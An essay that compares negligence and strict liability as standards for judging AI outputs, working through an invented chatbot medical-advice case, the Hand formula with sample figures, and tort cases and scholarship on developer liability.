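# Negligence and Strict Liability as Models for Judging AI Outputs

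## Two ways to judge an AI output, and the law that matches each

Negligence and strict liability are the two main rules that courts in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, use to decide who pays for an accident. Under negligence, a person or company pays for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, whoever carries on certain activities or sells certain products pays for the resulting harm, however careful they were. Judges and legislators developed both rules for people and businesses long before there were lawsuits over AI, but the contrast between them still helps in deciding whether an AI system's answer was acceptable when something went wrong afterwards.

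In an invented case, Ruth and Daniel describe the same symptoms to a chatbot in the same words. It gives both the same reply, that they most likely have a mild illness that clears up within days, and that they should rest and see a doctor if it gets worse. The reply is sensible given what they typed. Ruth recovers by the weekend, but Daniel has a rare and dangerous illness that starts with the same symptoms. He stays at home because of the reply and suffers a permanent injury that early treatment would have prevented. Were both answers acceptable?

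Many people will say yes, because the chatbot had no way to tell Ruth and Daniel apart. They are applying an *ex ante standard*, which judges an output (one answer or action that an AI system produces) only by what anyone knew or could have known when the system produced it. Others will say that an answer that damaged Daniel's health can't have been acceptable, however sensible it seemed at the time. They are applying an *outcome-based standard*, which judges an output by what it caused. The two identically worded answers must get the same verdict under an ex ante standard, but Ruth's can pass and Daniel's fail under an outcome-based one.

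The two standards also disagree when a careless answer happens to do no harm. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with crushing chest pain to sleep it off, and the pain turns out to be indigestion. The answer was terrible by an ex ante standard but unobjectionable by an outcome-based one, since it did no harm.

In these definitions, what a chatbot "could have known" includes more than the facts a user types. If one more question would have revealed something decisive, the ex ante judgment includes whether the chatbot should have asked it. "Cause" also means more than "came before". If Daniel would have stayed at home even after the chatbot told him to go to a clinic, the reply made no difference to his injury, so an outcome-based standard gives no reason to judge the reply badly either.

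### What an injured person has to prove

Courts have long applied versions of both standards in tort law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains how tort cases differ from criminal and contract cases. The injured person, rather than the state, brings the case, usually to obtain money, and the defendant doesn't face prison. The injured person needs no contract with the defendant, because the rights that tort law protects don't depend on a prior agreement. To win, the injured person must show that each element of the claim is more probable than not, a much lower standard than the criminal one of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The great majority of tort cases settle before trial. Juries decide many of the rest in the United States, and judges decide most of them elsewhere.

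If Daniel sues, he is the claimant (the "plaintiff" in American courts). The obvious defendant is the developer, the organisation that trained and released the chatbot. To win in negligence, Daniel has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

**Duty.** The developer must have owed Daniel a duty to take care. In the classic case, *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords described a duty towards anyone whom one can reasonably foresee injuring. A man who asks a medical question and then acts on the reply seems to be owed that duty. But Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that negligence law imposes a duty to guard against purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. On his reading, a consumer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent may have no negligence claim at all, even if the developer was plainly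 careless.

Negligence requires a **breach**, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts consider what risks it could foresee, how bad the harm might be and how burdensome a safeguard would have been (the Hand formula expresses this weighing as arithmetic). The standard is "objective", so a defendant can be sincere and still be liable. In the leading case, a farmer learned that his hayrick might spontaneously catch fire. He tried to reduce the danger but made it worse, and the fire spread to his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his honest best but held him liable because a reasonable person would have done better. Courts likewise judge what a defendant could have known by what a reasonable person in that position could have known.

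**Causation.** Daniel has to show that the developer's carelessness caused his injury. If the developer carelessly failed to make the chatbot ask a question, Daniel has to show that the question would probably have got him to a doctor in time.

Daniel must have suffered **damage**, meaning a loss of a kind that the law recognises. Ruth has no case because she came to no harm, and a court will not hear a claim based only on harm she might have suffered.

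In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on liability for AI harms. *AI liability*, a commentary on the statement by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the taskforce found no conceptual barrier to applying negligence principles to AI. The commentary adds that the result in each case will depend heavily on its facts. The taskforce also expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in an AI supply chain, which leaves negligence as the most likely framework where no contract governs the loss.

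Of the four elements of negligence, only breach is a purely ex ante question about how the defendant behaved. Causation and damage depend on what happened later, so the ex ante standard for outputs corresponds to breach alone rather than to a whole negligence claim. Someone who reviews a chatbot's outputs directly can mark down a careless answer that hurt nobody, such as the advice to sleep off the chest pain, even though a court would never get to consider it.

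Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove breach. The usual examples are blasting and keeping wild animals. If a zoo's tiger escapes and mauls someone, the owner pays for the injury even if the fence was excellent. The claimant still has to prove causation and damage, and also that a strict rule covers the activity or product, which is not the case for most activities. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains that strict liability for AI would let people recover for damage a system caused without showing that its developer or deployer had failed to take reasonable care. Daniel would have to show that the reply led to his injury, but he would not need to identify anything the developer should have done differently.

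Strict liability is the part of the law closest to an outcome-based standard, but it fits only loosely. A blasting company can be ordered to pay for a neighbour's cracked wall even if it did nothing wrong, so the order doesn't mean that its conduct was unacceptable. Product-defect law falls between negligence and strict liability, since an injured user often doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to show that the product was defective.

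It remains uncertain whether any form of strict liability applies to American developers. Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them at present. He notes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

### The answer, the pattern of answers and the developer

A complaint about Daniel's answer might be about the particular output he received, the way the system generally responds to people who describe those symptoms, or the developer's conduct. That conduct covers what the developer tested, what information it gave the system and what it monitored after release. People switch between these three targets without noticing, and the verdict on each can differ.

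Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a model's output could be acceptable even though its developer was careless. A user asks a model whether a certain mushroom is edible. The model says yes, the user eats one, and it is poisonous. If the model made the answer up, one could call it negligent, by analogy with a professional who invents facts for a client. But if the model looked the mushroom up in a reference database that its developer had attached to it, and the database was wrong, the model may have behaved perfectly well given the information it had. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be absurd for that to excuse the developer, who may have been careless in choosing the database.

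A second case of his shows that an ex ante standard based on "what could have been known" must specify whose knowledge counts. A developer offers several models through one website. A user says things to one model that suggest she is suicidal, and that model keeps the conversation in its memory. A week later she asks a different model a question that would be innocent coming from almost anyone else, and the reply gives her information that could help her end her life. The second model had no sign of danger, but the developer held both conversations. The reply was acceptable given the information available to the model, but may not have been given the information available to the developer.

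The mismatch can also go the other way, with careful conduct producing a bad output. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law-reform body for England and Wales, describes how AI systems routinely "hallucinate", giving false information that often looks highly credible, and how even their developers struggle to explain why a system produced a given output. A developer could do all reasonable testing and still release a system that occasionally tells someone a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat.

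One proposal in the legal literature is to judge a model by its pattern of answers, and call it negligent when its error rate is worse than a suitable baseline, such as the error rate of competent doctors making the same diagnosis. Ramakrishnan raises two difficulties. The comparison becomes circular once most doctors rely on the model, because the model and the profession then make the same mistakes. And a general-purpose system often has no human baseline. If an AI assistant that runs a whole house malfunctions and the house burns down, there is no obvious group of humans whose rate of causing house fires could serve as the comparison.

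These are strong objections to using a baseline to decide who pays, but they seem weaker against the idea that the pattern matters at all. A developer trains a system that will answer thousands of people who sound like Daniel and doesn't write his reply itself, so it can only make choices about the pattern. An error rate can't show whether Daniel's own reply was good, though, because a system with an excellent record still gives some bad answers.

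Courts judge the developer, or some other person or company involved, because an AI system is not a legal person and so owns nothing, owes no duties and cannot be a defendant. The Law Commission traces many of the legal problems around AI partly to this fact. Its paper ends by considering whether to grant AI systems some form of legal personality, which it calls a "potentially radical option", and says that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, works from existing law. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons read it as focusing on human decisions around the system, including whether people tested it and understood its limitations. They add that the statement does not bind courts but will probably influence them.

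*New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports that the taskforce rejected treating the chatbot as an employee to get around this in English law. An employer is vicariously liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The taskforce reasoned that an AI tool cannot itself be liable, so there is no liability to pass to anyone else. AI's lack of legal personality does not exempt developers from liability. A California statute that Ramakrishnan cites prevents defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

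A Rhode Island bill combined the two standards differently. As AI Frontiers described it in June 2025, when it was pending in the state senate, the bill would make developers pay for injuries to people who were not users of the system, if the AI's actions would have counted as negligent or intentional had a human performed them. Daniel, as a user, would have got nothing. A developer could be liable even after taking considerable care. The bill therefore judges the output by an ex ante test, as if a human had done the same thing, but holds the developer strictly liable. A legislature can choose one standard for outputs and another for developers.

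Ramakrishnan would resist the mixture. For him the "ultimate lodestar" is the developer's negligence, and a model's good or bad behaviour matters only as far as it bears on that. This is persuasive about who should pay, but it leaves open what a good output is, and a developer needs some view on that before it can train a system to produce one. Ramakrishnan allows that a developer may be wise to train its models to "take reasonable care". Courts built that standard for people, and it has limits when applied to a model's outputs.

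### A running example with numbers

The following figures for Ruth and Daniel's case are invented, like the rest of the story, and don't describe any real illness or product.

Of 10,000 users who describe these symptoms to the chatbot, 9,990 have a harmless illness and 10 have a dangerous one. The chatbot could ask one extra question before it replies, which would send 208 users to a clinic, including 8 with the dangerous illness. Each dangerous case the chatbot misses leads to an injury, counted as a $500,000 loss. A clinic visit costs the user $150 and prevents the injury.

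## The case for judging outputs by what could be foreseen

Ruth and Daniel typed the same words, so the chatbot's developer can only improve the reply they both get. If a reviewer marks Daniel's answer as bad because he came to harm and Ruth's as good because she didn't, the developer could satisfy both marks only by changing the reply for Daniel alone, which nobody could have done. Averaging marks over thousands of users would be more useful, but that means grading the reply by how it tends to turn out, which is close to applying an ex ante standard.

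It also seems unfair to treat the two answers differently when only luck made their outcomes differ. Few people think less of a doctor whose sound advice turned out badly for one patient in a thousand. A standard based on foresight can still be demanding, as negligence cases show.

### The reasonable person

In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer was sued after his hayrick caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. The neighbour had warned him repeatedly, and he had said he would chance it. In court he pleaded that he wasn't intelligent enough to have known what would happen. The judges answered that if each person only had to be as careful as their own judgement allowed, the standard would vary from one defendant to the next and would be no rule at all. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) retells the case and proposes holding AI systems to the standard that courts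 apply to people.

Rane argues that because everyone knows models behave erratically, such behaviour is itself a foreseeable risk and does not excuse a developer for a harmful output. She says people should deploy an erratic model only with reasonable precautions, if at all. A developer may be able to predict that some users with Daniel's symptoms will receive a wrong answer, even without being able to predict the exact wrong answer Daniel will receive.

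A reasonable person may be more careful than the average person. Average drivers sometimes text at the wheel, as Rane points out, but a reasonable driver doesn't. A whole industry can also fall short of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs were towing coal barges along the American east coast when a gale sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed the weather reports that had led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, because a receiver cost little and an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Following common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care but doesn't prove it.

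Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, applies these rules to the people who build AI models. An unpaid hobbyist would have to know what a reasonably prudent modeller knows, just as a newly licensed teenager has to drive as carefully as everyone else. Ignorance of a commonly used technique would be no defence, and neither would following industry standards if the whole industry lagged behind. But Choi would not expect developers to use cutting-edge research that few people have put into practice.

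Reasonable people also ignore some risks. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and it struck a woman in the road outside. The club could foresee this, because balls had landed in that road about six times in thirty years. The House of Lords still found the club not liable, because the chance of hitting anyone was so small that a reasonable person would have felt free to carry on. But Lord Reid, one of the judges, said in a remark Ramakrishnan quotes that nobody should play cricket at all on a ground where it can't be played without creating a substantial risk. In 1966 another court, the Privy Council, added that a reasonable person would remove even a small risk if doing so was easy and cheap.

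*Bolton v Stone* would help a developer less than it helped the cricket club. If a chatbot makes a mistake once in a thousand conversations, the risk in any one conversation may seem negligible, but a developer whose system holds millions of conversations can be sure that the mistake will happen often.

### The Hand formula

Judge Hand returned to the subject in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken away from a pier in New York Harbor, drifted into a tanker and sunk. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Had he been on board, he could have called for help in time to save it, so the court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. Hand said that the answer depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L) and the burden of taking the precaution (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent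 when

B < P × L

Hand put no figures on any of the three. He concluded that, in a crowded wartime harbour, it was fair to expect the owner to have someone aboard during working hours. The running example has figures, so we can do the sum for two precautions that were not taken: asking the extra question and sending everyone else to a clinic.

| Precaution | Clinic visits added | Cost of visits | Injuries avoided | Loss avoided |
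|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the extra question | 208 | $31,200 | 8 | $4,000,000 |
| Also send all remaining users to a clinic | 9,792 | $1,468,800 | 2 | $1,000,000 |

Asking the question imposes an average burden of $3.12 per conversation and has an 8 in 10,000 chance of preventing a $500,000 loss, an expected benefit of $400. A chatbot that doesn't ask is therefore negligent by a wide margin. Sending the remaining users to a clinic costs $150 each and avoids an expected loss of about $102 each, so not sending them isn't negligent, even though two people suffer permanent injuries as a result.

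If Daniel is one of the eight people whom the question would have caught, he has a strong complaint against a chatbot that didn't ask it. If he is one of the other two, the chatbot would still have told him to rest after hearing his answer, so the omission made no difference to him. An outcome-based standard would count his injury against the chatbot in either case.

The result also depends on comparing each precaution with the next best alternative. Without the extra question, every careful chatbot should send all 10,000 users straight to a clinic, because that would cost $1.5 million and avoid $5 million in injuries. But asking the question prevents eight of the ten injuries for $31,200, and the other 9,792 visits would prevent only two more. Treating the two precautions as one would hide this difference and make a good answer look careless.

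The formula is less objective than its arithmetic makes it look. If a permanent injury were valued at more than $734,400 instead of $500,000, the only careful reply would be to send everyone to a clinic. Some people will also object to weighing injuries against clinic bills at all. Lord Reid took something like this view in *Bolton v Stone*. He thought a risk could be too small to matter, but the difficulty of avoiding a substantial risk was no excuse. A judge who followed him might well call the risk here substantial, since about one in 4,900 of the remaining users suffers a permanent injury. Both approaches are ex ante, since they rely on what the developer could have known about the risk beforehand, but they can lead to different judgments of the same reply.

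### Whose reasonableness sets the standard

A sensible friend who heard Daniel's symptoms might tell him to rest and see how he felt. A triage nurse would probably ask the extra question. So whether the chatbot's reply was reasonable may depend on whether we compare it with what an ordinary person, a professional or another AI system would say.

Rane wants developers to test models against what society would expect of a reasonable human in the same situation, and to treat that as a minimum. She also wants them to consider both the number and the kind of mistakes a model makes. A mistake that users could understand and work around is less serious than one no human would make.

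She acknowledges that her proposal has limits. She would exempt systems that are valuable because they do what no human would, such as those that play Go or predict the shapes of proteins, as long as they stay within their narrow tasks. Ideas of what is reasonable also vary with time and place. For example, a system built in an American laboratory to spot poachers from the air might flag African farmers who are shooting predators to protect their livestock. People can argue in court about whether conduct was reasonable, but ordinary people can't yet do that with an AI system whose workings they don't understand. She also doesn't think anyone can neatly quantify reasonable behaviour in advance, so her proposal is more useful as a guide for testing than as a score.

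Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the standard for AI should be objective. In some areas of law, by contrast, a person is liable only if they had a certain state of mind. An American politician who sues over a false statement, for example, has to show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Courts accept that this lets some harmful speech go unpunished, because a stricter rule would frighten people out of saying valuable things. Current AI programs have no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give them the same latitude. The programs also lack intentions in the human sense, so a rule that depended on intention might let everyone who uses them escape liability.

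Ayres and Balkin add that, in general, people shouldn't be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. A clinic that replaced its nurse with a chatbot would still owe patients the same care. This seems right, but it doesn't mean that the chatbot has to work as a nurse does. When a language model invents crimes that someone never committed, Ayres and Balkin compare it with a badly designed product, and ask whether the people who designed and trained it took reasonable care. They refuse to compare it with a careless journalist, because a language model doesn't investigate sources as journalists do.

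In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), Ryan Abbott goes further and judges the system itself. Choi (2024) reports in *AI Malpractice* that Abbott wants tort law to treat an AI like a person and to look at what it did rather than how it was designed. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, Abbott says that once AI is safer than people and a practical substitute for them, its performance should set the standard of care for humans too. If good chatbots routinely asked the extra question, a human adviser who didn't ask it would be careless.

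Ramakrishnan argues that Abbott's proposal is effectively strict liability, because it would make people answer for a "negligent" machine however careful they had been themselves. That objection is about who pays, so someone who only wants to grade outputs can set it aside. But comparing performance has a weakness for grading too. Mark Geistfeld, whom Choi cites, suggests that the maker of a self-driving car might avoid liability if the car is at least twice as safe as human drivers. Yet a system can outperform every human and still omit a precaution that would add almost no burden. Suppose that human advisers miss 20 of every 10,000 dangerous cases like Daniel's and the chatbot misses 10. The chatbot is twice as safe but still negligent under the Hand formula if it doesn't ask the question.

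The best comparison is probably with whoever would otherwise do the job, allowing for what the system can and can't find out. A chatbot sold as a health adviser should ask what a competent adviser would ask, but it shouldn't be faulted for being unable to feel a patient's abdomen. For tasks that no human does, such as running every device in a house at once, a reviewer can still apply the Hand formula by listing the precautions that were available and weighing each one.

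### A general standard for general-purpose systems

Ramakrishnan defends negligence on the grounds that foundation models are trained on very broad data and used for many different tasks. The same model may write software, discuss an illness and send emails. More specialised liability rules were designed for narrower situations. Product liability generally requires someone to have sold or distributed a product commercially, so it would not cover harm from a model that a developer uses only inside the company, or from one stolen because the developer guarded it badly. Vicarious liability depends on someone acting on another's behalf, which hardly describes a model that a stranger has downloaded and runs at home. The duty to take reasonable care covers all these cases, at least where there is a foreseeable risk of physical injury.

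Negligence is also flexible. Ramakrishnan accepts that the developer of a medical chatbot should perhaps pay without proof of fault if the chatbot makes up plainly false information. But if it offers a plausible diagnosis that happens to be wrong, he thinks strict liability would discourage developers from offering a very useful service, and this effect on benefits to other people is a large part of his case. Daniel's reply falls into the second group. A court applying negligence can distinguish between these answers, and can demand more of a chatbot that gives medical advice than of one that suggests recipes, without needing a separate rule for each use.

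His defence is qualified. He wants courts to widen the duty of care to cover some financial and emotional harm, and he thinks that lawsuits after the event can't replace regulation beforehand. The generality he values is also a drawback, because "take reasonable care" gives a developer very little guidance until someone specifies what it means for a particular system.

### Can anyone say what care in AI development is?

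Perhaps the most serious objection to the negligence position is that if experts can't agree on what a careful developer does, a judge may have nothing to compare the defendant with. Choi, who supports negligence liability, reports that people have tried for years to define "reasonable" software development, with little evidence that any one approach is safer than another. The leading American guidance on AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement and notes a lack of consensus on how to measure risks reliably.

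Tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* had no settled custom of carrying radios either, but Judge Hand could still see that a cheap receiver would have kept the barges out of a gale. Some precautions in AI development are about as easy to name. Ayres and Balkin list several for the risk that a model will make defamatory claims: choosing training material carefully, filtering harmful content, testing thoroughly, updating the system as new problems appear, and warning users when the risk is high. They add that a warning doesn't excuse careless design and that designers have to allow for foreseeable misuse.

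Claimants have also begun to name precautions they say developers should have taken. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, has sued OpenAI over its chatbot's behavior. As Ramakrishnan recounts, the complaint alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch a day before Google. Whether or not that is true, a court can understand the allegation and decide whether the extra testing was worth the delay. California and New York have also passed statutes that require the most advanced developers to disclose their safety protocols, which should give courts more protocols to compare.

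The difficulty is greater when nobody knows whether a precaution works. Everyone could see how a weather report would help a tug, but the value of another month of testing may be much harder to estimate, and the Hand formula cannot be applied without some estimate. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that some failures arise from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, leaving no reasonable precaution for a court to identify.

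Weil claims that courts have no precaution to point to. Ramakrishnan replies that there is at least one, which is not to release the model. Courts have sometimes found the decision to go ahead negligent in itself. In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid made the same point in his remark about cricket grounds. This answers Weil, but it leaves courts with a hard decision, because they have to weigh the loss of everything useful that a general-purpose model would have done against a risk that nobody can measure well.

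Choi suggests that courts could borrow the standard they use for doctors and lawyers. A court asks whether a professional departed from the established customs of the field, and someone who follows a respectable minority school of thought counts as careful. Custom therefore determines whether the professional was careful, whereas in *The T.J. Hooper* it was only evidence. This standard would allow competing methods while AI development is changing quickly, and courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices. Experts would testify about what the customs are. The danger is that an industry with lax customs would set its own standard.

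In *AI Malpractice*, Choi reserves a professional standard of care for work that requires judgement because the field is inexact, that carries a high risk of bad outcomes, and that society can't do without. In 2024 he doubted that AI had become essential. He also thought deep-learning methods might be uniform enough for experts to agree on ordinary standards of care, at least for large parts of the work. He preferred strict liability for the immediate term, with courts moving to a professional standard or to ordinary reasonable care as AI became part of everyday life. His case for starting with strict liability therefore weakens as people come to depend on AI, even if experts still disagree about what careful development involves.

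## The case for judging outputs by their results

Choi starts with strict liability because experts can't yet agree on what careful AI development involves. Other supporters think strict liability would be fairer even if experts did agree. Suppose the developer does what the Hand formula requires, and its chatbot asks the extra question. The chatbot still tells two people with the dangerous illness to rest, and each suffers a $500,000 loss.

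Under negligence law, those two people recover nothing because nobody was careless, but they still have a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* describes tort law as one institution, along with insurance, that lets people shift the cost of a misfortune to others. If the developer doesn't pay for the loss, the injured users or their insurers will.

### Whoever profits from a risk should pay for it

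In *Powell v Fall* (1880), a man drove a steam traction engine along a public road, and its sparks set fire to a haystack. The trial judge held him liable even though he had managed the engine with all reasonable care, and the Court of Appeal agreed. If people who ran such engines could keep the profits without paying for the damage, those living beside the road would bear part of the cost of a business in which they had no share.

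Keating (1997) defends a modern version of this argument in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*. Enterprise liability is strict liability for the accidents a business characteristically causes. A railway or factory that operates for long enough will injure someone however carefully it is run, so these injuries are a predictable by-product of a planned activity. Keating thinks those who benefit from the activity should bear the cost of the injuries, which for a product includes the buyers as well as the manufacturer. He cites a study by James Henderson which found that judges in product cases appeal to fairness more often than to efficiency, although they have more trouble explaining why a result is fair.

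The argument applies even to a developer that satisfies the Hand formula. Once the chatbot has asked its question, telling the remaining 9,792 people to rest is reasonable under the formula. All of them save the price of a clinic visit, but two of them bear the whole $1 million loss. If all 9,792 paid about $102 into a fund, the fund could compensate both victims in full, and everyone else would still be $48 better off than if they had paid for a clinic visit. Strict liability comes close to this arrangement by making the developer pay the victims and letting it charge its users.

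### Risks that run one way

People who gain nothing from an activity have a stronger complaint still. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argues that we should all accept the risks we impose on one another, but that anyone injured by a "nonreciprocal" risk, one greater than and different in kind from any the victim imposes in return, has a right to compensation. Two aircraft flying near each other create the same risk of collision, but an aircraft passing over a house endangers the people inside, who pose no risk to the pilot. American law as Fletcher described it followed this pattern, with strict liability for damage on the ground but not for collisions in the air.

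The homeowner has the same right whether or not the flight was worthwhile. Fletcher sees weighing a risk's social benefits against its expected harm as a rival way of deciding cases, one that sacrifices some individuals to the welfare of the group. He also uses reciprocity to explain much of negligence law, since a careless driver imposes more risk on other drivers than drivers ordinarily impose on each other.

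He doesn't judge by results alone, however. He compares risks, which exist before anyone gets hurt. He also allows excuses on grounds of fairness, for instance when the defendant couldn't have known about the risk.

The chatbot exposes Daniel to a risk of serious injury, and he exposes the developer to no comparable risk by typing in his symptoms. But Daniel chose to ask the chatbot, whereas people under a flight path don't choose to have aircraft overhead. Keating points out that Fletcher defends only one form of enterprise liability in this way, a manufacturer's liability to bystanders. The Rhode Island bill similarly covered only people who weren't users of the system.

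In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2014) finds no compelling moral reason behind Fletcher's principle and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. These seem better questions to ask about a chatbot. Daniel benefits from free and immediate advice, which weakens his claim. But he could hardly have avoided the risk, because he had no way to tell his illness from Ruth's. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot may have had no benefit from the robot and no chance to avoid it.

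### Should losses lie where they fall?

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the United States Supreme Court, made the best-known objection in *The Common Law* (1881). He argued that the person who suffers a loss from an accident should bear it unless someone else was at fault. Moving the loss to another person takes lawyers and courts, and if neither person did anything wrong, it is hard to see what the expense achieves. By this argument, the developer should not have to pay for two users' bad luck, because it asked the question it should have asked.

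Holmes himself supplied part of the reply in an 1897 lecture that Keating quotes. He observed that tort law grew up around isolated wrongs such as assaults, while the courts of his day dealt mainly with accidents from railways, factories and similar businesses. A business can estimate what it will owe for accidents and include the cost in its prices. The public then shares the loss in small amounts, instead of one defendant taking on a ruinous loss in place of one victim. Holmes also noticed that juries seemed to find this fair.

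The two injuries would cost an average of $100 for each of the 10,000 conversations in which someone described these symptoms. That is expensive for a chatbot reply, but users already bear the same average cost through a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing $500,000. Most people would rather pay a small certain sum than run that kind of risk.

Fletcher would not count the developer's ability to spread losses as a reason for making it liable. Keating reports his view that spreading losses is a way of distributing wealth, while tort liability should depend on what people have done. A bank could spread Daniel's loss too, and nobody thinks it should pay. Keating agrees that liability must rest on the defendant's actions, but he thinks running an enterprise that puts people at risk counts as such an action. This seems correct. The ability to spread a loss makes it cheaper to shift, but only the developer's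 part in creating and profiting from the risk explains why it should bear the loss.

### When nobody can see inside the system

Supporters of strict liability also doubt that injured people can prove carelessness when they can't find out why an AI system did what it did. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many tort scholars expect this proof to be infeasible in ordinary cases. In mainstream tort theory, that difficulty justifies strict liability for companies that distribute AI commercially. A company that has to pay for every injury has a reason to take sensible precautions, including those that no claimant could identify.

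The law professor David Vladeck makes this case most directly. As *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) describes his proposal, courts would infer liability from the bad outcome whenever nobody could establish fault. The paper calls this essentially an insurance system run by the courts.

But Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that claimants can often prove their case despite the "black box". Negligence law has an objective standard, so a court can ask whether the defendant behaved reasonably without reconstructing how a model reached its answer. The tests for defective design are similar. Without knowing anything about the model's internal workings, Daniel could argue that one more question would have caught eight of ten dangerous cases. He would need the figures, though, which the developer probably has. If secrecy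 about test results is his main obstacle, a court could order the developer to disclose them, which is a much smaller change than abolishing the need to prove fault.

The case for strict liability is stronger where disclosure wouldn't help because the developer doesn't understand the failure either. Even then, difficulty proving fault doesn't mean the developer was at fault, though it does mean that a negligence rule would leave some victims of careless developers without compensation. A strict rule would compensate those victims, but it would also make careful developers pay for the harm their systems cause.

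### What an injured person still has to prove

Even under strict liability, results alone do not decide who pays. The Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability* contrasts strict liability with absolute liability, under which a home insurer pays for a kitchen fire even if the owner went to work and left the stove on. Strict liability is narrower because the defendant can still raise defences, which may include the injured person's own conduct. Osborne adds in *Strict Liability*, a chapter of a Canadian textbook, that the defendant must have caused the loss in the particular way the rule prescribes.

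The claimant also has to show that a strict liability rule covers the case. Fletcher notes that owners are strictly liable for damage done by wild animals but not by domesticated pets. The bites may be identical, so the results can't explain the different treatment. This could be the hardest step for Daniel, since it is unclear whether any strict liability rule covers a chatbot's reply.

He then has to prove causation, as he would in negligence. The harm must also be of a kind that the rule covers. According to Erdélyi and Erdélyi, common-law courts generally require that the defendant could have foreseen at least the type of harm, even in strict-liability cases. Wrong medical advice can obviously leave an illness untreated. But if Ruth felt reassured, went for a walk and was hit by a car, hardly anyone would expect the developer to pay, even though the reply contributed to her accident.

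If a strict rule covered the chatbot and all the injured users stayed at home because of its replies, the developer would owe the following amounts.

| What the chatbot does | Injuries | Owed in negligence | Owed under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask the extra question | 10 | $4,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Asks the extra question | 2 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

When the chatbot doesn't ask, only the eight people whose injuries the question would have prevented can win a negligence claim. Strict liability adds $1 million in both rows, which pays for the two injuries that no precaution worth its cost would have prevented.

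### Paying without being blamed

A developer that asks the question and pays the $1 million has not been found careless. Fletcher discusses a similar case, *Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), in which a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm, when putting out to sea would have been foolhardy. The storm battered the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage to the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the captain had acted reasonably, and an earlier case had recognised a captain's right to shelter at a dock even without the owner's consent. The court still made the shipowner pay, because the captain had deliberately used the dock owner's property to save the ship.

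The order to pay did not imply that the captain should have acted differently, as a finding of wrongdoing would have. In the next storm, he should stay at the dock again and the shipowner should pay again. Fletcher similarly argues that strict liability typically covers reasonable risks, which a court would not order the defendant to stop taking.

The same distinction applies to outputs. A reviewer who marks the chatbot's reply to Daniel as unacceptable is telling the developer to change something. If the chatbot asked every question worth asking, the only change left in the example is to send everyone to a clinic, which costs more than it saves. A court that orders the developer to pay Daniel $500,000 still lets the developer give the next user the same reply. So the developer could accept without contradiction that the reply was good and that it owes Daniel the money.

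Some writers connect strict liability with a kind of wrong. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that people owe each other human care, and that anyone who hands this work to a machine unable to perceive or act as a human would has failed in that duty, even if the decision to use the machine was reasonable. On this view, strict liability compensates the people harmed. The argument fits a clinic that replaces its triage nurse with a chatbot better than it fits a man who asks a chatbot at midnight because he has nobody else to ask. It also doesn't support judging outputs by their outcomes, because if delegating care to a machine is a failure, the developer failed Ruth and Daniel equally.

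### How far the proposals go

Gabriel Weil would hold the developers of advanced AI strictly liable and add punitive damages in some cases. Ramakrishnan notes that Weil also considers a stricter standard for general-purpose foundation models than for narrow ones. Renee Henson's proposal covers only catastrophic harm. Current law doesn't go as far. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that the California statute that stops defendants from blaming an autonomous AI doesn't create strict liability. A company can still defend itself by showing that it tested the system properly and used reasonable safeguards.

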